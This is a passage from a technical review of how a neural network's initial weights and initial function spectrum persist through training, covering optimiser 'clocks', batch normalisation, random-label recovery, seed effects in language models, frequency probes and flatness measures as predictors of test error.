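Unlike gradient flow, real training changes $D$. With steps of size $\eta$, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, but a smaller term remains, so each step multiplies $D$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks $D$ much faster, as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Adam scales the steps for $a$ and $b$ separately, so the terms proportional to $\eta$ no longer cancel and $D$ can move quickly, though not always towards zero.

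This gives three clocks, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$ and $B$ is the batch size:

$$T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac1B\sum_k\eta_k^2,\qquad T_{\text{decay}}=\lambda\sum_k\eta_k,\qquad T_{\text{Adam}}=\sum_k\eta_k .$$

The first clock depends on $B$ because smaller batches give noisier gradients, which raise the average of $g^2$. Forgetting should be well under way once the relevant clock passes about 1.

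If the gradual reduction in learning rate is ignored, the clock for the basic SGD recipe reaches only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. Adam's clock reaches 94 after 300 passes. The weight-decay clock gives a more specific prediction, that a tenfold increase in learning rate should have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the penalty. Two settings at batch size 128 both put this clock at 0.94. A learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.01 gave a spread of 18.5 points, and a learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 gave 17.4. When the second penalty was raised fivefold, the clock reached 4.7 and the spread fell to 0.9.

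The clocks order the recipes well. The two-parameter model explains test error less well, because all its solutions have the same product $ab$ and so compute the same function. Its initialization affects only the final weights, which no test example could reveal. In larger networks, initialization can also affect the learned function, as Woodworth and co-authors showed for diagonal linear networks, but Das and colleagues present the clocks as an organising principle, not as a theorem about real networks.

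### Memory of scale or memory of the initial function?

The networks in this study use batch normalisation, which gives each unit's signal a fixed mean and variance across a batch. If all the weights feeding a unit grow by a factor of $c$, the normalisation divides the factor out, so the network computes almost exactly the same function.

The last layer of such a network usually has no normalisation after it, so raising $\sigma_w$ from 0.1 to 2.5 makes the initial function 25 times as large, apart from a constant for each class, without changing its mix of frequencies. A different mix of frequencies therefore can't explain the 26.5-point drop in these networks.

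The sweep changes the speed of learning much more. If multiplying some weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged, the gradient for those weights becomes $c$ times smaller. The weight vector is also $c$ times as long, so its direction changes $c^2$ times more slowly. The largest scale is 25 times the smallest, so the first SGD steps turn the weights 625 times less. Das and colleagues mention this effect in an appendix, noting that batch normalisation partly removes the scale's effect on the network's function but not its effect on optimisation.

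If the effect explained everything, accuracy would depend only on the ratio $\eta/\sigma_w^2$, and a larger initial scale would do no harm with a suitably larger learning rate. Their learning-rate ablation makes it possible to check this, by pairing SGD runs that have similar ratios but different scales:

| Batch size | Learning rate | $\sigma_w$ | $\eta/\sigma_w^2$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
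| 128 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 81.7% |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 72.7% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 67.8% |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 80.9% |
| 16 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 80.9% |

The match is close in three of the four pairs. In the other pair, the network with larger initial weights did five points worse, so the larger initial function may have done some harm. Most of the initial network's lasting influence in this experiment therefore seems to come from the effective learning rate. The pattern does not hold at batch size 16 with a learning rate of 0.1, but those networks fitted only about 91% of their training images.

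This would also explain why 5,000 passes didn't help. When the scale of the weights doesn't affect the output, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each SGD step makes them slightly longer and lowers the effective learning rate further. Weight decay shortens the weights, which raises the effective learning rate again. Adam's steps don't shrink when the gradients do, so its effective learning rate varies by a factor of about 25 across the sweep, rather than 625.

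Das and colleagues also tried layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each example instead of across a batch. With augmentation and batches of 128, the SGD spread was 15.2 points, against 18.9 for batch normalisation. This doesn't separate the explanations, because layer normalisation also cancels the effect of the weights' scale. Better tests would be a network without normalisation or an antisymmetrical initialisation, which removes the initial function but keeps the kernel. Das and colleagues didn't try either, and they didn't measure any spectra.

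Each seed gives a different initial function, but at a given scale the choice of seed hardly affected test accuracy. Even for SGD with batches of 128, the recipe under which initial scale had the most lasting effect, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.3 and 0.7 points. This doesn't count against the claim about initial spectra, because random draws at the same scale have similar spectra.

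### Which ingredients would remove a ripple?

A training recipe that removes the effect of the initial weight scale may still leave a ripple from the initial function in the trained network. In the linear model from the kernel regime, a ripple that is zero at every training point comes from the part of the initial parameters that gradient descent never changes.

SGD doesn't change that part either, whatever the learning rate or batch size. Adam can change it, because it rescales each parameter's step separately, but nothing directs that change towards the ripple-free solution.

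Weight decay removes the ripple because it multiplies the part of the parameters that produces it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. If momentum of 0.9 is counted as a tenfold increase in learning rate, less than a millionth of that part would remain after the full standard recipe. Augmentation also helps, because the added training points expose a ripple that sparser samples miss. But shifted and mirrored images expose it only along the directions in image space that correspond to shifting and mirroring.

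Ramasinghe and co-authors trained without augmentation, so their results concern a setting in which initial high frequencies have an unusually good chance of surviving.

Weight decay still can't erase every effect of the initial weights. In the modular addition network that He et al. studied, each neuron's random initial weights helped determine which frequency it would learn. Once a neuron has learned a frequency that the task needs, minimizing the loss keeps the neuron at that frequency, even after the initial weights that favored it have decayed to zero.

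### Recovering from memorised labels

A network that has memorised random labels is a harder test of forgetting than one with large random weights. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of augmentation, momentum and weight decay with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the networks fitted essentially every training image in the second round of training.

| Added to plain SGD | From ordinary random weights | From memorised random labels |
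|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum and weight decay | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three, the random-label start did no harm, even when Liu and colleagues made it worse by having the network memorise more randomly labelled copies of each image. In their example with two clusters of points in a plane, augmentation and weight decay also turned the convoluted boundary back into a simple one far from both clusters.

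The full recipe thoroughly replaced the random-label weights it started from. The distance from those weights to the final ones was 12.4 times the size of the final weights. By the triangle inequality, the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so most of that distance came from the weights shrinking.

Weight decay easily explains this. At the learning rates used, 350 passes of decay alone would shrink an initial weight to about 4% of its value, and adding momentum would leave essentially nothing. But decay can't be the only cause of recovery, because momentum repaired nearly all the damage without it. Momentum probably helped by making the effective steps larger, since a higher learning rate also helped a lot in the experiments on scale.

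But larger steps weren't enough in every case. Liu and colleagues' plain SGD started with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, settings at which the spread across initialisation scales was only 8.1 points. ResNet-18 still lost almost 29 points when it started from the random-label solution. The comparison is rough because the networks and learning-rate schedules differ, but it suggests that a recipe can remove most of the effect of initial scale without removing the effect of a badly structured initial function.

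### Escaping with noisy labels

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) started from an even less promising network, a ResNet-18 with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. Following Liu and colleagues, they produced it by training on random labels and then on the correct ones. Almost nothing pushes ordinary SGD away from such a solution. When the network fits every example, each example's gradient is close to zero, and so is the noise from choosing a batch.

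They then kept training, but flipped each label with probability 0.2, drawing new flips at every step. Test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of what ordinary SGD reached from random weights. A second run, which started from a network trained by full-batch gradient descent to 76% test accuracy, fully matched ordinary SGD. Neither run used data augmentation or weight decay.

The two-parameter model shows why this works. Each step multiplies $D$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$, so forgetting stops when the model fits its data and $g$ reaches zero. Noisy labels keep $g$ fluctuating around zero. The resulting changes in the product $ab$ cancel on average, but $g^2$ is never negative, so $D$ keeps shrinking. Das and colleagues simulated SGD on this model with a target that cycled through 0, 1 and 2, and $D$ fell to about zero. However, their simulation had conflicting targets built in. A network that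 fits all its training examples has no such conflict, so SGD should erase the influence of its initialization much more slowly after that point.

Damian and colleagues proved that, in regression, label noise acts like an added penalty on the loss's curvature, summed over all directions. The penalty gets stronger with larger steps, noisier labels and smaller batches. When the network fits the training data exactly under squared error, this curvature equals the average of $K(x_i,x_i)$ over the training inputs, where $K$ is the tangent kernel. In the two-parameter model, the average is $a^2+b^2$, which is smallest when $D=0$.

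In the kernel regime, the tangent kernel is fixed, so the penalty is fixed too and label noise can't reduce it. A ripple that doesn't show up at the sample points would remain. ResNet-18's recovery must therefore have involved feature learning. Its test accuracy rose as curvature fell, but Damian and colleagues didn't measure the function's frequencies, so it is unclear whether the network lost high frequencies as it recovered.

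### Language models start with small outputs

Language models predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, by giving each token in the vocabulary a score. The initial scores are usually small. Under the convention used for GPT-2, output weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each score is a weighted sum of 768 signals of size about 1, so its typical initial size is $0.02\times\sqrt{768}\approx0.55$. To give one token a probability of 99% in a vocabulary of 50,000, the model has to raise that token's score about 15 above the others.

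Some newer schemes make the initial outputs smaller still. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) is designed to let one set of learning rates work for networks of any width. Its output weights shrink as $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, so the initial output is a sum of $n$ random terms of size $1/n$. That sum is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/64 for a width of 4,096. Many practitioners set the output weights to zero. This makes the initial function exactly zero, as an antisymmetrical start does, but it also changes the kernel, because the hidden layers receive no gradient until the output weights have moved.

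With outputs this small, the initial function can have little direct effect on the trained model. If the outputs start at exactly zero, every seed has the same empty spectrum, so any difference between the trained models has to come from the hidden weights or the order of the data. Das and colleagues list μP and language models among the cases they didn't study.

Large-scale pretraining also rarely produces a model that fits its training data exactly. A model that trains on most of its text only once keeps getting new examples, some of which will expose errors that a small, fixed training set would miss.

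### Random transformers have favourite tokens

Small initial outputs can still have structure. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and recorded which next token scored highest. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token out of about 50,000 scored highest for up to 10.2% of the sequences. Changing the random seed changed which token this was. In a small LLaMA-2-style model, the most frequent top token scored highest for less than 0.1% of sequences, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on the model's design.

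The cause lies in units such as ReLU, whose outputs are never negative and so don't average to zero. Two unrelated random inputs to a ReLU layer come out with a cosine similarity of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, because both contain the same average. An untrained attention layer roughly averages over the tokens in a sequence, which cancels the differences between tokens and keeps the shared part. In a simplified model with sequences of length $T$, Li and colleagues show that the similarity rises to

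$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The model's internal state then depends very little on what the sequence contains, and whichever token best matches the shared direction tends to win.

Much of this initial function is close to a constant, which is the lowest possible frequency. The initial network's preference for a particular token also causes error on almost every training example, which gives training a strong signal to correct it. A high-frequency ripple between training samples would cause little training error, so that signal would be much weaker.

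Li and colleagues nevertheless report that traces of these preferences persist. Their method, SeedPrint, uses the traces to tell apart models that differ only in random initialisation, even after extensive training and on quite different data.

### Detectable traces and test error

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that generated text can also be traced to the model that wrote it, even when the models trained on exactly the same data. A difference in random seed alone can be enough to make their text distinguishable.

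A consistent difference between models can be detectable even when it is far too small to affect performance. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compare models by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average gap between the log-probabilities that two models give to tokens drawn from the first. Suppose this gap is 0.0001 per token. Even if the first model described the language perfectly, the second model's loss would be only 0.0001 higher. But over 100,000 tokens generated by the first model, the gaps add up to about 10, giving odds of 22,000 to 1 that the text came from the first model rather than the second.

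*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on performance. It compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was largely stable across seeds, but the individual answers varied. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a score of 0.5 means they chose the same answer on about 62% of them.

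That disagreement probably developed during training and wasn't left over from the initial function. Leftover disagreement should be strongest early in training and then fade, but agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 steps and fell to 0.5 by 10,000. Each seed also changed how the training text was divided into batches, so these runs can't show how much of the disagreement came from the initial weights.

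Only two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, had clearly unusual accuracy for their size. They were also the only runs with spikes in their training loss, which suggests that unstable optimisation caused the difference.

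## Does low frequency predict low test error?

Initial high frequencies that survive training do harm only if they worsen the network's predictions. They appear to do so in the experiments of Ramasinghe and colleagues, where networks that started with high frequencies ended with rougher curves or lower test accuracy. Whether low-frequency solutions are better in general depends on the function the network should learn. For image classifiers, it also depends on where among the images the function varies quickly.

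### Measuring frequency with thousands of inputs

For image classifiers, researchers have to rely on substitutes for the full spectrum. Ramasinghe's group used input gradients, which grow with the output's size as well as its frequency, and which describe the function only at the images where they are calculated. For example, if the training points are x = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, the ripple 1 − cos(10π(x − 0.5)) has zero value and zero slope at each of them, so adding it to a function doesn't change the gradients there.

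Measuring a classifier's output along lines between images detects such ripples. Fridovich-Keil and co-authors blended one image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded a trained classifier's class probabilities at each step. They took the Fourier transform of this sequence and calculated what share of its strength lay above 0.05 cycles per step, so any wave that repeats in fewer than 20 steps counts as high-frequency. For functions of known frequency, this share rose with the frequency.

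Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use similar lines but add up the changes in the output along them, ignoring their sign. A function that climbs once from 0 to 1 scores 1, and a function that goes from 0 to 1 and back five times scores 10. This total variation is easier to calculate than a Fourier transform, and they found that the two correlate closely. Like input gradients, total variation grows with the size of the output.

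Label-noise probes test something different, namely which frequencies a network learns easily. Rahaman and colleagues had added waves to the labels of two classes of digits. Fridovich-Keil's group extended the method to ten classes by making the labels less certain for some images than for others. For an image $X$, they took a fraction

$$S(X)=\alpha\bigl(1+\sin(2\pi f(\|X\|-m))\bigr)$$

of the probability away from the correct class and shared it equally among all the classes. Here $\|X\|$ is the overall size of the image's list of pixel values, $m$ is the average size, $f$ is the frequency of the wave and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The difference between the network's loss on clean validation labels and its loss on wavy ones shows how far it has learned the wave.

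The classifiers learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency more readily. This casts doubt on the idea that a stronger preference for low frequencies is always better, because wider networks often generalise better too. The probe also requires training a new network for each measurement, and changing the labels makes it hard to study the effect of the training data.

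### Where accurate classifiers vary quickly

The most informative measurements were of the function's frequency along lines between pairs of CIFAR-10 images. More accurate classifiers had lower frequencies between images of the same class and higher frequencies between images of different classes. Fridovich-Keil and co-authors saw this pattern across six architectures, and when they trained for longer, used more data, improved the augmentation or trained a network to copy the outputs of a regularised one. Overall, the changes that raised accuracy tended to raise the function's frequency.

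So a low overall frequency doesn't predict low test error in these classifiers. A good classifier gives nearly the same answer to every picture of a cat and changes its answer abruptly between cats and ships.

Part of this pattern may result from accuracy rather than cause it. A classifier that is confident and correct at both ends of a line from a cat image to a ship image has to switch somewhere along it, and an abrupt switch contains high frequencies. An unsure classifier can change gradually. A halfway blend of the two images isn't a natural image, so the classifier's behaviour there may not affect its test error.

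A test with mixup, which trains on blends of image pairs, gives somewhat better evidence because it varies one setting, the strength of the blending, in both directions. Mild blending increased the gap between the two kinds of line and improved accuracy, while heavy blending reduced both.

The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. Frequencies between classes rose during training, but frequencies within classes fell for some architectures and rose more slowly for others. ResNet-50 had its highest within-class frequencies on classes whose pictures differ most from one another. This makes sense if a varied class needs a more complicated function.

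These results are compatible with the damage from random-label pre-training. Such pre-training should raise frequencies within classes, where accurate classifiers have low frequencies. Ramasinghe and colleagues measured gradients over a batch of training images without separating the two directions, so their measurements can't confirm this.

### Smoothness in place of test error

In regression, Ramasinghe and colleagues used smoothness in place of test error. They argue that without other knowledge of the target, the least complex function that fits the data is the best guess. Smoothness is related to frequency through the earlier bound on how sharply a curve can bend, $|g''(x)|\le 4\pi^2\int k^2|\hat g(k)|\,dk$. Because of the factor $k^2$, a wave at 5 cycles per unit of x adds 100 times as much to the bound as an equally strong wave at 0.5 cycles. The bound can be loose because waves with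 different phases partly cancel. The relation is exact for total squared curvature: $\int|g''|^2dx=16\pi^4\int k^4|\hat g|^2dk$.

Neither formula includes the target function. Suppose a ReLU network starts with the wave sin(10πx) and keeps it after training on the earlier samples of sin(πx), at x = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If the true function were sin(πx) + sin(10πx), the samples would be the same, so training would go exactly as before. But the jagged solution would have no error, while the smooth solution, sin(πx), would have a mean squared error of 0.5. If the true function were sin(9πx), which also passes through the same samples, the smooth solution would have an error of 1, twice that of a flat line at zero.

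Ramasinghe's group generated slowly varying targets, so smoothness probably ranks their networks correctly by test error. Because they knew the targets, they could have calculated the true error. Smoothness is a reasonable substitute for test error when the question is only whether a random initial ripple does harm, because in the kernel regime such a ripple adds to the error on average, whatever the target. It is a poor way to compare architectures, since one may suit fast-changing targets and another slow ones.

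MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, prove a bound that includes the target. (MacDonald and Lucey also worked on the Ramasinghe papers.) Suppose a network fits every training point and every test point lies within a distance δ of some training point. Moving from the training point to the test point, the network's output can drift by at most δ times its maximum steepness $L_f$, and the true answer by at most δ times the target's maximum steepness $L_{f^*}$. The error is therefore at most

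$$\delta\,(L_f+L_{f^*}).$$

Making the network smoother reduces only the first term, so with a steep target the bound stays large even if $L_f$ is tiny. There is also a limit to how smooth the network can be while fitting the data, because if two training points 0.1 apart have answers that differ by 1, any function that fits them has a slope of at least 10 somewhere. More data helps by shrinking δ, but slowly. If the data vary in ten directions, halving δ takes roughly a thousand times as many examples.

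### Tasks that favour faster functions

Earlier experiments with random weights showed that ReLU networks mostly compute simple functions. In a 2025 paper, Teney's group studied when this is a disadvantage. They used data to learn the activation function, which is each unit's response to its input, and represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines. They trained a new network with this function, measured the error on validation examples, adjusted the points to reduce that error, and repeated the process.

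Searching for a better activation function hardly improved on ReLU for classifying four sets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles the popular GELU. ReLU's bias toward simple functions therefore seems close to ideal on these tasks.

The result changed when the network was trained on the same images with squared error to output the class number itself. Learned activation functions were now clearly more accurate than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The class numbers are arbitrary, so the output may have to jump between distant numbers for visually similar classes.

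Teney and colleagues found other cases where ReLU was a poor choice:

- On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between tables, and for some of them it was low.
- On images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half revealed the label, ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, they scored no better than chance. A different activation function moved the preference towards the photograph, although with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.
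- On modular addition, a learned activation function made training about ten times as fast. One function learned from 22 arithmetic tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.

Tuning the activation function to the data barely improved image classification, so the obvious advantage of a tuned function over a fixed one can't alone explain the improvements on other tasks. Frequency can't explain all of them either, because on one set of images, networks with equally complex functions had different accuracies. Changing the activation function changes the tangent kernel and the function prior as well as the initial spectrum, so these results concern the whole preference for low frequencies, not just the starting function.

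### Networks that represent pictures

A coordinate network represents a single picture or shape by mapping the coordinates of a point to the brightness or colour there. So, unlike in an image classifier, the picture's frequencies are also the function's frequencies. A photograph of gravel needs a high-frequency function, and a network strongly biased toward low frequencies will blur it.

Networks of sine units can learn fine detail quickly, but deep ones tend to produce false detail between the pixels they trained on. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik, 2025) traces this to the initial weights. Under the usual initialisation for sine networks, each extra layer multiplies the variance of the initial function's slope by about 1.2. Thirty extra layers multiply it by about 240, which makes a typical slope 15 times as steep.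 The default weights in the software library PyTorch have the opposite problem, because each extra layer multiplies the variance by one third.

Their new scheme has a factor of exactly 1. It also keeps the signals in deep layers small, where a sine unit is nearly linear and adds few new frequencies. Most of the initial energy then stays below a chosen cutoff at any depth. They recommend setting the cutoff at the highest frequency that the sample spacing can determine.

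To test this, they trained networks with ten hidden layers on a 128-by-128 grid of points from a picture, then used the networks to draw the picture at 512 by 512. Most other designs produced noisy detail between the training points, while the new scheme gave a much cleaner picture. This is what we would expect if the claim about initial spectra were true, but the new weights also change the tangent kernel, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the initial function.

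Two months later, Wang and Alkhalifah (2026) recommended almost the opposite in *Target Noise*. They pre-trained a sine network on pure noise for 200 steps before training it on a photograph. The pre-trained network started out behind an ordinary one but overtook it within 100 steps and stayed ahead. Ramasinghe's group had used much the same procedure to make networks worse.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Wang and Alkhalifah trained on all 512 × 512 pixels and measured the error at those same pixels, so false detail between pixels didn't affect the result. The initial noise also caused error at every pixel, so reducing the training error meant removing the noise. This happened quickly because, after the pre-training, the kernel's eigenvalues fell off much more slowly, and the network learned high frequencies almost as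 readily as low ones. The theory for a fixed kernel implies that a network that can add fine detail quickly can also remove it quickly.

This speed is a drawback when the training data contain errors. In a denoising test, where a convolutional network learned to reproduce a noisy picture, the pre-trained network's match to the clean original peaked after about 1,500 steps, then declined as the network began to copy the noise, while the ordinary network was still slowly improving. But when the network was given only a low-resolution version of a picture, pre-training gave better reconstructions at every stage, so a noisy start doesn't always harm the reconstruction of details missing from the training data.

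### Flatness as a rival predictor

Many researchers expect solutions at flat minima to generalise well. A minimum is flat if the training loss hardly rises when the parameters change slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The trace adds up the curvature over all directions, and the largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

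In Experiment 5, the one with 20 random targets, Ramasinghe and colleagues compared flatness with smoothness. The averages were:

| Network and start | Trained curve | Hessian trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, low-frequency | smooth | 31,110 | 49,782 |
| ReLU, high-frequency | rough | 134,213 | 257,875 |
| Gaussian, low-frequency | smooth | 59,447 | 26,520 |
| Gaussian, high-frequency | rough | 40,479 | 12,597 |

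The smoother ReLU solutions were flatter, as the flatness account predicts, but the smoother Gaussian solutions were sharper. Initial frequency predicted roughness in both cases.

The figures are approximate. At an exact minimum the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, so the trace can't be smaller than the largest eigenvalue, but for the ReLU networks it is. Either those networks hadn't quite reached a minimum or the estimates contain a lot of error. The comparison also favours frequency, because the measure of success, smoothness, is itself a measure of low frequency.

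Held-out images provide a fairer test, and flatness predicted accuracy on them when the architecture was fixed. For each of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency start led to a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy. But flatness was useless for comparing architectures. ConvMixer's trace from an ordinary start was 0.32 and ResNet-18's was 13,561, although their test accuracies differed by only four percentage points.

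### What a flatness measure can establish

In the two-parameter model $f(x)=abx$, the Hessian's trace at a perfect fit is $a^2+b^2$. If the data require $ab=1$, the weights (1, 1) give a trace of 2 and the weights (10, 0.1) give about 100, although both compute the same function. Dinh et al. (2017) showed that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by it can likewise make a minimum sharper in deep ReLU networks without changing the function. A sharp minimum therefore doesn't necessarily have high test error.

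A flat minimum can still be informative. In this example $a^2+b^2$ is never less than $2|ab|$, so a small trace guarantees a gentle slope. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, prove a more general inequality for networks that fit their training data exactly:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{Tr}(H).$$

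The left side is the average squared input gradient, $W_1$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, and $H$ is the Hessian of half the mean squared error. The inequality holds because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights. If a unit receives the product $wx$, raising the input by $\varepsilon$ changes the product by $w\varepsilon$, and raising the weight by $\varepsilon$ changes it by $x\varepsilon$. A network that is insensitive to its weights is therefore also insensitive to its inputs, unless the first-layer weights are large.

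Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between a network's sensitivity to its inputs and its sensitivity to its weights, across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. But this correlation can fail depending on the size of the first-layer weights, which may explain the Gaussian exception. The Gaussian networks that started with low frequencies had smaller initial weights. If those weights stayed small, the networks could be smooth even at sharp minima. MacDonald and colleagues also attribute the exception to similar factors, and argue that flatness improves generalisation only when it comes with smaller input gradients.

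Some newer measures of flatness don't change when the layers are rescaled. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied two of these measures to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm (higher is sharper) |
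|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 |

The best network was about 170 times as sharp as the worst, and the second measure gave a similar ratio. So rescaling doesn't explain why flatness failed to predict low test error here.

The flatness may be a side effect of confidence, though. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.99999 makes the curvature about a thousand times smaller without changing any classification. The plain network fitted every training image, so its loss was probably close to zero, which would make its minimum look flat however badly it generalised. Augmentation makes the training images harder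 to fit and keeps the loss higher.

In a second experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. A narrow gap requires a function that changes quickly between the classes, so sharpness, like frequency, partly depends on the function needed to fit the data.

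MacDonald and colleagues compared sharpness with the size of the input gradients in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularisation, including augmentation and SAM. In every case, the input gradients tracked the gap between training and test loss more closely than sharpness did. The main exception came at the highest learning rate, where larger batches reduced the gradients at the training images but widened the gap. They suspect that the gradients varied more from place to place in those networks, so measurements at the training images missed steep regions nearby. Measuring along lines between images, as Fridovich-Keil's group did, could test this.
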